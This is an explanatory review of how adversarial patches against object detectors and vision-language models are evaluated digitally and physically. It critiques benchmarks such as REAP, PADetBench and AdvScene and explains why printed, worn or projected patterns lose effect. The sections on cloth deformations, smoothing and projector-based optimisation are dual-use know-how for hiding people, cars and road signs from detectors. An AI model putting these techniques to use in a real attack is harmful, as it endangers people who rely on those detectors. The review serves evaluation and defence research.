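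The IoU threshold matters most for models that always return a box. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the cASR of Qwen3-VL rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, while that of InternVL3 rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%. A missing box counts as a failure at any threshold, so the stricter threshold added fewer failures for InternVL3. Qwen3-VL's increase doesn't necessarily mean that the patch moved its boxes far, because vision-language models tend to place the edges of a box imprecisely even without an attack. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether the gray set was rebuilt at each threshold. If it wasn't, some boxes may have failed the stricter test under the gray patch as well.

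Vision-language models usually have no confidence threshold, but the wording of the prompt can change the result as much as a threshold can. With the patches unchanged, three other prompts raised MiniCPM-V's cASR from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%. For LFM2.5-VL, three other prompts lowered it from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%. MiniCPM-V's ranking as the most robust of the eleven models therefore depends on the prompt that Liang and colleagues used to train its patch.

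## How is success measured with a real pattern and a real camera?

In a digital test, a researcher can make two images that differ only in the pattern. Two photographs always differ in other ways too, because the sun moves, people shift their weight and the camera refocuses between shots, and any of this can change a detector's score. Researchers also have to print, mount and photograph every pattern, so most physical tests are small. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises earlier work for presenting isolated successes that don't show where a patch stops working. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* argues that no published attack had passed a realistic physical test of context, light and geometry together, although its own experiments used images from the PASCAL VOC benchmark.

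### Controls, conditions and repeats

A sound test records the same scene at least three times: with no pattern, with a harmless pattern of the same size, and with the adversarial pattern. The first two are controls, and they matter most at a distance, where detectors miss more people even without an attack. Suppose that at 3 metres a detector misses a person in 5% of trials with the harmless pattern and 65% with the adversarial one, and that at 9 metres it misses them in 55% and 80%. The adversarial pattern's raw success rate rises with distance, but its gain over the harmless pattern falls from 60 percentage points to 25.

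The researcher also has to record the distance, angle and light for every image, and covering all their combinations takes many photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* used 540 phone photographs of 30 patches, taken at five light levels, three distances and angles from −90° to 90°. Five light levels and three distances already make 15 combinations, so 18 photographs per patch can't have covered all of them at several angles. The test still showed clearly that the attacks got weaker with distance, as average precision rose from 60% to 85% when the camera moved back to 9 metres.

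Repeating a physical test at every distance and angle multiplies the work. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports 20 experiments for each combination of distance and angle, using a printed patch 24 cm square. This is more than most papers report, but if the patch works in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate still runs from about 30% to 70%. The digital tests in *AngleRoCL* (2025) cover every degree from −90° to 90°. Photographing a patch 20 times at each of those angles would take 3,620 photographs at a single distance.

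Video seems to solve this problem, because a camera records hundreds of frames in a few seconds. But neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so they aren't separate trials. Suppose someone walks past a camera ten times and each walk gives 100 frames. The detector misses them in every frame of five walks and in no frame of the other five. Both ways of counting give a success rate of 50%, but with very different precision:

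| Unit counted | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, treated as independent | 500 of 1,000 | 47% to 53% |
| Walks | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |

Real outcomes are usually less uniform within a walk. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that n frames are worth,

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of frames per walk and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same walk. In the example ρ is 1, so the 1,000 frames are worth 10 trials. Even with a ρ of only 0.1, they would be worth about 92.

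A success rate over all frames also gives the most weight to the positions that were filmed the longest. If the walker pauses where the patch works well, the rate rises even though the patch hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by calculating a separate rate for each range of distances and angles, and by counting walks or fresh set-ups instead of frames.

### A screen and cardboard people

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a way to make physical tests repeatable. The researchers stood life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled light and placed a digital screen in front of them. This let them show each patch in the same position, with a black screen and random noise as controls. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres, from up to 45° to either side and from up to 20° above or below. For each patch, they took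 the detector's highest score in every frame and averaged these scores.

The researchers' own patches, which have larger areas of uniform colour, beat the older patch by Thys and colleagues at most distances and angles. The effect of all trained patches tended to shrink with distance, but the curves had large spikes. The angle results were also less regular than expected, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. The patch and the pose were fixed, so the researchers suspect that losses in the imaging process and ambient light caused the spikes. If results vary this much in a laboratory, an outdoor test at one or two distances can easily mislead.

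The method gives up some realism. A screen emits light, while paper reflects it, and a screen doesn't introduce printing errors. A cardboard cut-out doesn't move like a person, and from the side it looks narrower instead of showing a profile. The average score is also hard to translate into a success rate. An average of 0.4 could mean a score of 0.4 in every frame, or 0.8 in half the frames and zero in the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the person in every frame in the first case and in half the frames in the second.

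### Three substitutes for field tests

Researchers can also reuse existing photographs. *APRICOT* was the first public dataset of printed patches photographed in real surroundings, with notes on each patch's position, warping and angle to the camera. Its images, about 1,000 in total, show only patches made for the dataset, so researchers can't use it to measure a new attack's success.

Three newer benchmarks let researchers insert any pattern. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) renders patches onto road signs in real street photographs. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a driving simulator. *AdvScene* (May 2026) reconstructs real places in 3D and puts the patch into the reconstruction.

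| | REAP | PADetBench | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | real photographs | simulated towns | real places, rebuilt in 3D |
| Can the camera move? | no | yes | yes |
| Size | 14,651 signs | 7,200 images per attack | 2,457 views in each of 87 scenes |
| Check against real photographs | appearance of the patch, 44 pairs | none reported for detector output | appearance and attack success, about 2,100 photographs |

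### REAP: patches rendered into street photographs

Hingun and colleagues took 8,433 photographs from the Mapillary Vistas dataset and worked out for every sign how a patch on it would look. For the geometry, they located fixed points on the sign and warped the patch in the same way as the sign's surface. For the light, they changed each pixel value P of the patch to

α · P + β,

where β is the sign's 20th percentile of brightness and α is the difference between its 80th and 20th percentiles. On a sign in shadow with percentiles of 0.1 and 0.4, a white patch pixel (1) becomes 0.4 and a black one (0) becomes 0.1.

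Researchers photographed 11 real signs in four settings, each with and without a printed patch, to check how accurately the patch was rendered. Warping the rendered patch in perspective reduced the error in the position of its corners by about a third, compared with only shifting and resizing it. They measured how closely the rendered patch resembled the printed one, but not whether a detector responded to both in the same way.

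The attacker in this benchmark knows the detector's parameters and makes one patch per class of sign. Success means that the detector found the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch. The main version has 100 classes of sign, and a simpler version groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. For comparison, the researchers ran the kind of test common in earlier papers, with one synthetic sign per class pasted onto random backgrounds. Each cell gives Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO in that order:

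| Patch | Signs missed, 100 classes | ASR, 11 classes | ASR, synthetic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 / 18.5 / 14.1% | – | – |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 / 33.7 / 32.0% | 39.2 / 38.9 / 28.0% | 73.1 / 88.6 / 56.9% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 / 42.7 / 35.4% | 56.1 / 52.8 / 38.4% | 88.3 / 91.1 / 72.6% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 / 72.8 / 62.8% | 82.0 / 86.1 / 83.5% | 99.6 / 100 / 96.4% |

Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that existing attacks fail on most images holds for the smallest patch on every detector, but the largest pair makes all three detectors miss at least half of the signs. On a 36-inch stop sign, the smallest patch covers about 9% of the surface and the largest pair about 37%. The researchers reasonably argue that such a large patch would attract attention, but earlier physical tests used patches of about the same size. Some figures in the paper's text also don't match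 its tables. The text gives an increase of 8 to 12 points in the miss rate for the smallest patch in the 11-class version, whereas the table shows 23 to 32. The figures in the text may come from an earlier version of the paper.

The low success rates may partly reflect a weak attack. In the 100-class version, the attacker had only five photographs to make each patch, and Hingun and colleagues acknowledge that more might help. In the 11-class version, the attacker had 50 and the patches did better, even though they expected that version to favour the defender. The two versions differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the number of photographs mattered. The main results also lack a plain patch as a control, so they don't show how many signs the largest patches hid simply by covering more than a third of the surface.

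The gap between the last two columns is the more important result. On YOLOF, the smallest patch succeeded on 88.6% of synthetic signs and 38.9% of real ones. Without a patch, each detector missed nearly the same share of signs in both tests, so the synthetic signs weren't harder to detect. The classes of sign that were easiest to attack in the synthetic test were often not the easiest in the photographs. However, the researchers made a separate patch for each test, so the gap reflects differences in the patches as well as in the images.

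Lighting affected measured success more than geometry did. Pasting in patches without adjusting their brightness and contrast raised measured success by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. A test with bright patches on dim signs therefore exaggerates the threat.

### PADetBench: a simulated street

Lian and colleagues built their benchmark in CARLA, an open driving simulator, with 23 attacks and 48 detectors. A simulator can repeat a scene exactly and change only the pattern. For each attack, they combined 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather, 8 compass directions, 2 camera heights, 5 distances and 3 locations, for a total of 7,200 images. As controls, they rendered the same views with clean objects and with random noise on the objects' surfaces.

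The benchmark paper argues for recall over mAP because an attacker wants to raise the share of objects missed, which is 1 − recall. Unlike mAP, recall doesn't depend on false boxes. This argument is sound for hiding attacks, but how the benchmark applies it is less clear, because the paper describes the "50" in its measure mAR50 as a confidence threshold of 0.5. In the usual COCO scoring, the 50 refers to an IoU threshold, and recall includes boxes with very low confidence. If the benchmark follows COCO, a pattern that cuts a car's score from 0.9 to 0.1 might not lower recall at all, although most working systems would then miss the car.

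Vehicles were easier to hide than people. Average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for pedestrians. Lian and colleagues point out that many vehicle attacks take 3D shape into account, while attacks on person detectors mostly use flat patches that work under narrower conditions. AdvTexture, the best attack on pedestrians, makes some allowance for 3D shape.

Lian and colleagues define the success rate as the relative loss in recall or mAP compared with the clean images, 1 − M_attack / M_clean, where M is either metric. For some attacks on pedestrians the rate is negative, which means that the detector scored higher with the pattern than without it. This can happen when a conspicuous shirt makes a person easier to find. Lian and colleagues interpret the negative rates as doing worse than random guessing, but that does not follow from their formula.

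The random-noise control changes the picture for vehicles too. The following figures are mAP at the "50" setting, for the clean car, the car with random noise, and the car with ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern that was among the strongest attacks:

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE | Success rate of noise | Success rate of ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 51% | 82% |
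| ATSS | 83.0% | 47.7% | 23.1% | 43% | 72% |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9% | 79.1% | 76.1% | 15% | 18% |

On YOLOv8, random noise degraded detection almost as much as ACTIVE did. Of the eight vehicle attacks compared, four degraded detection less than noise did on Faster R-CNN, five on ATSS and six on YOLOv8. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the attacks were designed for aerial images or for fooling depth estimation.

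Many attacks also did worse than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions. Attacks on YOLOv7 became more effective when they removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, which supports the explanation based on conditions. Averages therefore depend on the mix of conditions tested, and the benchmark gives all ten kinds of weather equal weight, which few real streets would match.

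The main weakness is the simulation, because the paper describes no test comparing it with matched photographs. The paper invites readers to tell simulated images from real ones and then reveals that all of them are simulated, but an image that looks real to a person can still affect a detector differently from a photograph.

### AdvScene and the operational envelope

A printed patch stays the same after the attacker has put it up, while the camera's view of it keeps changing. *AdvScene* therefore replaces the single success rate with an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds:

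E = {θ in Θ such that S(θ) = 1}.

Here θ is one viewing condition, made up of the camera's position, direction and lens settings. Θ is the set of all conditions studied, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In practice, the researchers sample many conditions and report success rates for groups of similar ones.

The method starts with photographs of a clean object taken from many sides. 3D Gaussian splatting turns these into a cloud of soft coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from any viewpoint. An existing attack then computes a patch for one chosen view, the anchor view. To place the patch in the 3D scene, the program recolours the blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones for fine detail. Many arrangements of blobs would match the single picture of the attacked object, including a patch floating in front of the surface, so the program keeps the new blobs close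 to a flat plane on the object and penalises changes elsewhere in the scene.

### The test against real photographs

To check the method, the researchers printed patches and stuck them on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs of each object, estimated the camera's position for each photograph, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. They also tried the simpler method of warping the flat patch to fit the view and pasting it over the clean rendering. The attack targeted an image classifier (a Vision Transformer), not an object detector, and succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

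Over all the photographs, the real patches succeeded in 45.26% of cases. The 3D renderings gave 45.96% and the flat overlays 51.72%. The paper turns these differences into consistency scores of 99.30% and 93.54%, by subtracting the gap in percentage points from 100. Both methods look good until the results are split by distance and angle:

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | 3D rendering |
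|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
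| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

At distances under a metre and viewing angles beyond 45 degrees, the overlays predicted success in 59.85% of cases, but the real patch almost never worked. The researchers think an overlay keeps too much of the patch's head-on appearance, which a real patch loses when viewed at a slant. The overlays predicted too little success in six of the other seven groups, which offset most of this error in the overall average. The mean absolute error per group is 19.0 percentage points, about three times the gap between the overall predicted and real success rates.

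Errors in the 3D renderings also partly cancel out, so the overall error is 0.7 points while the average error per group is 6.3. Beyond 3 metres, the renderings overstated success by 15 to 17 points. The flat overlays were more accurate at that range, though they understated it. The researchers suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels, and they treat only the results at shorter distances as reliable.

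The consistency score also doesn't measure whether the real and rendered patches work in the same photographs. If the real patch works in only one half of the photographs and the rendered patch works only in the other half, both success rates are 50% and the score is 100%, even though the outcomes differ in every photograph. Counting the photographs in which the outcomes match would be a stricter test.

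At angles beyond 45 degrees, the real success rate rises from 0.19% within a metre to 66.89% between 1 and 3 metres, which is higher than the head-on rate. Distance alone probably doesn't explain this increase. There were only seven objects, so one group may consist largely of photographs of an object with a weak patch and another of photographs of an object with a strong one. The roughly 2,100 photographs therefore amount to far fewer than 2,100 independent trials.

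### What changes the envelope

The researchers then applied the method to 59 scenes of single objects from the CO3D dataset and 28 driving scenes with road signs from Waymo. They varied nine aspects of the view one at a time, such as distance, sideways angle and zoom, with 91 settings for each and three noise variants per setting. These series therefore don't show what happens when a patch is both far away and at a slant.

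In the CO3D scenes, attacks meant to produce a chosen label worked best near the anchor view and soon failed as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera mattered less, because the patch keeps its size and stays on the same part of the object. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles. Round and square patches did about equally well.

How the patches were trained made a larger difference. Without EOT, patches hardly worked outside the anchor view. Varying the geometry during training considerably widened the range of conditions in which they worked. Training with only blur, noise and compression left success close to zero in most conditions. Penalties for unprintable colours (NPS) and rough patterns (TV) had little effect on that range, but the renderings don't simulate a printer's errors, so the printing penalty had little chance to help. When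 the researchers moved patches to other scenes with the same kind of object, success fell almost to the level without a patch. All of these comparisons tested whether a patch could make a classifier output a chosen label, which is harder than hiding an object.

### Detectors on driving scenes

For the driving scenes, the attacker tried to hide road signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The paper plots the attack gain as curves without stating rates. The patches still hid signs in favourable views, but the gain fell faster than in the CO3D scenes as the camera's angle, distance and framing changed. In traffic, the signs are smaller and often at a slant to the camera, and the backgrounds are busier.

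The range of camera positions where the patches worked was also lopsided around the anchor view. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, and the anchor view was not head-on. Moving the camera one way makes the sign look more slanted or pushes it towards the edge of the picture, while moving it the other way may not. A single angle limit, such as "works within 30 degrees", would therefore misdescribe these patches.

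The two detectors responded differently to the same changes of view, so detectors that seem equally vulnerable in the anchor view can differ widely a few metres further on. The researchers suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture near the sign, while RT-DETR uses more of the surrounding scene, but they didn't test this.

The evidence for the detector curves is weaker than for the classifier figures, because the researchers did not compare any detector's output on the renderings with its output on real photographs. The renderings overstated success against the classifier at distances beyond 3 metres, and drivers see most signs from farther away than that. The error may be smaller than the distance suggests, because a large sign at 10 metres can fill as many pixels as a book at 3 metres. The renderings also leave out changes in weather and shadow, motion blur, and reflections from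 the patch's surface.

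## Why do printed patterns lose effect in front of a camera?

The printer, the surface, the lighting, the lens, the sensor and the software that resizes the picture all change the attacker's pattern before it reaches the detector. The attacker can simulate some of these changes during training, but many patterns that work well as image files still have little effect in front of a camera.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the loss on five objects, including a cup and a potted plant. They pasted a patch into the image of each object, then printed the same patch as a sticker and photographed it from half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was as follows:

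| Detector and attack | No patch | Patch in the file | Same patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DPatch | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN, Robust DPatch | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Across both detectors, the patches lowered confidence by 0.31 in the digital file and by 0.07 in print. Distance can't explain the loss, because the camera was so close. The choice of attack may explain part of it, because DPatch wasn't designed for print. Lee and Kolter had found that its original version doesn't keep pixel values within the range an image can show.

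### Colours the printer can't produce

Printers cannot reproduce every colour in an image file. The non-printability score steers a pattern toward printable colours, but even these can look different on paper and change again in the photograph.

When Biton and colleagues compared digital patches with photographs of the printed versions, 99.34% of the pixels differed, even though they had used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. That percentage means little by itself, because 78.26% of the pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest change to any pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 (out of 255) for the printed patches and 75 for the unchanged scene. Some of the 221 may come from slightly misplaced stickers, since a small shift at an edge can turn a dark pixel bright.

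*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the colour change instead of penalising unprintable colours. The researchers printed a chart of 960 colours on a T-shirt, photographed it with a phone, and fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the photographed colour from the colour in the file. During training, the program applied this formula to the pattern before running the detector. The formula accounts for ink, cloth and camera together, but it only holds for that combination in similar light.

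### Folds in cloth

A shirt creases and stretches as its wearer moves, which no rotation or change of size can imitate. To measure this, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame, which showed how the cloth had moved between frames. A thin plate spline then filled in the movement of every point between the corners. For a point p with coordinates x and y, the shift in either direction is

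Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ · U(‖p − pᵢ‖), with U(r) = r² log r.

The first three terms move, stretch and slant the whole pattern, as if it were on a flat board. Each term in the sum bends the cloth around one corner pᵢ. The researchers fitted the numbers a and c to the filmed corners and trained the pattern on many such deformations.

They compared this pattern with one trained without the cloth deformations, and with one of the same size made from the same footage using Thys and colleagues' method. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but detected a companion in ordinary clothes.

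| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, real shirt | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, real shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without cloth deformations | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth deformations | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Training on cloth deformations raised success on the real shirt by about 20 percentage points for both detectors, but it did not reduce the share of the effect lost between the digital test and the printed shirt. On YOLOv2, all three patterns kept about three quarters of their digital success rate, probably because the digital test also used footage of moving shirts, so folds weakened the patterns there too. If so, the lost quarter must have other causes, such as printing and light. The best pattern did worse outdoors (47%) than indoors (64%), while new people and places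 made less difference (59%).

Success also depended on the wearer's posture. With the camera one to two metres away, the best pattern succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. Sitting hides part of the shirt from the camera, and training on folds can't compensate for that.

The real-shirt results in the table come from 928 frames in 24 videos, so the true rates are less certain than they would be with 928 independent frames. Xu and colleagues also used a high confidence threshold of 0.7, which makes people easier to hide, though both detectors still found over 97% of people in normal clothing at that threshold.

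### How many pixels are left?

A pattern that is W metres wide and faces the camera from d metres away covers

w = f · W / d

pixels, where f is the focal length of the camera expressed in pixels. For a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, f is about 1,660. If the detector shrinks the picture to a width of 416 pixels, f drops to 360. A patch 40 cm square, the size that Thys and colleagues printed, then keeps the following detail:

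| Distance | Width in the camera's picture | Width after resizing | Pixels on the whole patch | Width of cloth or paper per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 333 pixels | 72 pixels | 5,184 | 0.6 cm |
| 4 m | 166 pixels | 36 pixels | 1,296 | 1.1 cm |
| 8 m | 83 pixels | 18 pixels | 324 | 2.2 cm |
| 16 m | 42 pixels | 9 pixels | 81 | 4.4 cm |

Each time the distance doubles, the patch loses three quarters of its pixels. If the patch has black and white stripes 1 cm wide, each stripe gets almost two pixels at 2 metres. At 8 metres, each pixel covers more than two stripes, so the detector receives plain grey. The camera's original image still has two pixels per stripe at that distance, so the stripes are lost in the resizing, not in the lens or sensor. At 16 metres, the patch has shrunk to 9 × 9 pixels, but a person 1.7 metres tall is still 38 pixels high, which can be enough for a detection.

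An attacker can give up fine detail in advance by putting more weight on total variation, the penalty for rough patterns. Xu and colleagues tried this on YOLOv2:

| Weight on total variation | Success in files | Success on a real shirt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (more fine detail) | 82% | 51% |
| 3 (smoother) | 74% | 57% |

The more detailed pattern worked better in digital images but worse when printed on the shirt, so an attacker who chose the pattern with the best digital score would have printed the less effective one.

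A flat pattern also covers fewer pixels when viewed at an angle, because its apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle. It keeps 94% of its width at 20 degrees, 87% at 30 and 50% at 60. The T-shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees and 4 metres, but its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees. A 13% loss of width seems too small to explain that drop. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to part of the pattern turning out of view, since a chest is curved.

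### Light and movement

To a first approximation, the camera records a point on the print as

min(1, L · p + g),

where p is the printed brightness, L the strength of the light and g the glare, meaning light that bounces off the surface without taking on the ink's colour. Take two neighbouring areas with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. In full light without glare, they differ by 0.6. In shade with L = 0.3, they differ by 0.18, and a longer exposure can restore much of the contrast. With L = 1 and a glare of 0.5, they come out as 0.7 and 1, because the sensor can't record the 1.3 that the second area should have. The difference falls to 0.3, and no later processing can recover what the sensor cut off.

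Motion blur averages neighbouring parts of the pattern. A person walking past the camera at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm during a 1/50-second exposure. With the camera and detector in the table above, this smears the pattern across five pixels at 2 metres but only about one at 8 metres. So motion blur does the most damage at close range, where the pattern would otherwise keep the most detail.

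Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested how both light and movement affect printed patches used to hide cars from a detector viewing them from above. They trained the patches against a YOLOv3 car detector. They printed them either as a sheet of about 119 × 84 cm for the car's roof or as three 3.2-metre strips to lie on the ground around it. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony at a height of 40 metres, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

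They used two measures of how far the objectness score falls. In digital tests, the same image exists with and without the patch, so they calculated the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), the mean of (s − s′)/s over all cars, where s is a car's score without the patch and s′ its score with it. In physical tests no two frames match, so they used the objectness score ratio (OSR), the average score over frames with the patch divided by the average over frames without it. Subtracting the OSR from 1 gives a reduction that can be compared with the AORR, but the two aren't identical. If one score stays at 0.9 and another drops from 0.5 to 0, the AORR is 50% and 1 − OSR is 36%.

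| Scene and position | Fall in files (AORR) | Random pattern in files (AORR) | Fall in the field (1 − OSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The roof patches lost almost none of their effect on the side street. Their training simulated only simple changes in size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise, but it used photographs of the same street taken from the same height. Simulating such changes can apparently preserve a patch's effect when the camera's view in the field closely matches the view used in training.

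In the car park, the average fall over three cars was 51%, no more than a random pattern achieved when added digitally to images of the same site. Du and colleagues didn't test random prints on the real cars, so part of the effect in the field may come from just covering the roof.

Light and movement had modest effects. On the white car in the side street, the roof patch lowered the score by 80% in shade and 72% in sun, while on the grey car the two figures differed by no more than half a point. Compared with the same car parked in the sun, movement weakened the patch on the grey car (from 75% to 66%) but not on the white one. In the car park, the attack worked best on the blue car, but that was also the only car in shade, so the difference could be due to the car, the light or both.

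### The June 2026 aerial study

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of this work and got similar results, with an AORR of 72.59% for the roof patch and 85.51% for strips around the car. They conclude that strips work better in digital tests and roof patches work better in the field. They argue that strips depend on their position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of view disturb, while a roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible but untested. Although the paper describes a field test, it adds no new field evidence, because all 11 of its physical scores are ones that Du and colleagues had already published, whom it cites beside the table.

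Both studies also trained patches on images with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of sunlight. Measured by AORR, this made the patches weaker, even on test images with simulated weather. Woo and Lee conclude that weather training is unnecessary, but their own mAP figures point the other way:

| Roof patch | AORR | mAP | AORR, test images with weather | mAP, test images with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
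| None | – | 56.22% | – | 34.15% |
| Trained without weather | 72.59% | 5.98% | 64.09% | 7.07% |
| Trained with weather | 53.76% | 4.10% | 54.44% | 6.38% |

A stronger attack has a higher AORR and a lower mAP. The weather-trained patch is therefore weaker by AORR but slightly stronger by mAP, and the same is true of the strips. Du and colleagues left weather-trained patches out of their field test, so neither study shows whether these patches would do better outdoors.

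Woo and Lee also varied the weight on total variation for the strips. The AORR was 33% without this term, peaked at 81% with a weight of 1, and fell to 47% with a weight of 40, when the pattern had become almost a single colour. Some smoothing helps even when the pattern is pasted into image files rather than printed. This may be because the program shrinks the pattern when pasting it beside a car, which destroys fine detail much as distance does.

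### A sticker on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can avoid some of these losses. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, put a small transparent sticker on the lens, to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 while leaving other objects detectable. The sticker affects the same part of every picture, however far away the sign is. But nobody can line up single pixels on a lens, so the pattern consists of eight soft-edged ovals. In training, each pixel became

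(1 − α) · original colour + α · sticker colour,

where the opacity α was at most 0.4 at the centre of an oval and fell to almost zero at its edge.

| | In files: average precision for stop signs | Real sticker: stop signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 52.7% (95.17% without a sticker) | 42.27% |
| Random ovals | – | 20.57% |

Zolfi and colleagues compare a digital fall of 42.47 percentage points in average precision with the 42.27% of signs missed with the real sticker. The close match may be a coincidence, because average precision covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, while the miss rate depends on a single threshold of 0.4. It therefore doesn't show that the printed sticker kept its full effect. About half of the physical effect also came from simply having ovals on the lens.

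The camera filmed a computer screen playing driving videos, not a real street. This kept the printing and the lens realistic but left out sunlight on the sticker. In most scenes, the detector found the sign, but only very late.

### Optimising the pattern in the scene itself

Biton and colleagues developed a method called PAPLA that needs no simulation of printing or light. A projector throws a pattern onto the object and a camera photographs it. An existing attack, such as DPatch, then updates the pattern from the photograph, and the cycle repeats. The distortions from projector, surface, lens and sensor are already in each photograph, so the attack optimises what actually reaches the detector. With DPatch against YOLOv3, the confidence scores were:

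| Object | Printed sticker, one lens | Projected, one lens | Projected, higher score of two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The method removes the gap between file and scene because training and use take place in the same scene. If the scene changes, a gap opens again, and the last column suggests that a small change can be enough. At a threshold of 0.5, the car and the cup would count as detected again through the second lens, which sits right beside the first in the same stereo camera.

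The comparison with printed stickers is also uneven. The projector changed the picture about four times as much as the stickers did by the L2 norm, partly because its light spilled onto the surroundings. Biton and colleagues compared the projected patterns with clean, digital and printed versions, but not with a plain or random projection of the same brightness, so some of the projector's advantage may come from the extra light.

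The surface matters because a projector can only add light, and the object reflects only part of that light. A blue cup, for example, absorbs most of the red light in a pattern. The attack reduced the detector's confidence by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by 78% on green, 46% on orange and 45% on blue cups.

Biton and colleagues then ran the attack 81 times on a model car 33 cm long, once for each combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles. The median reductions in confidence were:

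| Condition | Settings | Median reduction in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Projector | 1,800 / 3,000 / 6,000 lumens | 6.7% / 9.2% / 29.6% |
| Room light | 100 / 200 / 400 lux | 12.7% / 10.6% / 8.9% |
| Distance | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 m | 0.7% / 15.9% / 76.5% |
| Angle | −20° / 0° / 20° | 10.5% / 45.5% / 6.3% |

Most of these medians are low, so even a pattern optimised in the scene often has little effect. Only distance had a statistically significant influence, and this result is odd because patterns normally weaken as the camera moves away. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car with or without a pattern. Detection may already have been unreliable at that range, although the unaltered car still scored close to 1 there in another test.

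Biton and colleagues call the method robust to lighting, but the 400 lux in their tests is roughly office lighting, and full sunlight is over a hundred times brighter. The angle figures also don't measure how well a single pattern works as the camera moves, because the program learned a new pattern for every angle.

In outdoor tests, Biton and colleagues used projected patterns to lower the score of a parked car from 0.95 to 0 and that of a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The scores fluctuated during training. The method needs a stationary object with a solid surface and a clear line of sight from the projector. Biton and colleagues recommend printed patterns for moving objects and for objects such as bicycles, which have too little surface to project onto.

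### What a natural appearance costs

Most optimised patterns are a jumble of bright colours that people notice at once. One way to make them look ordinary is to use a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and a second network trains it by trying to tell its pictures from real ones. The attacker can search for the z whose picture best fools the detector, instead of changing the pixels directly. If J is the hiding loss, then

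min over z of J(G(z)) ≥ min over δ of J(δ),

because every picture the generator can make is also a possible pattern δ. A natural-looking pattern can match the best unrestricted pattern but never beat it, at least on the loss that the attacker optimises. In practice a search can get stuck, so a particular natural pattern may still beat a particular jumbled one.

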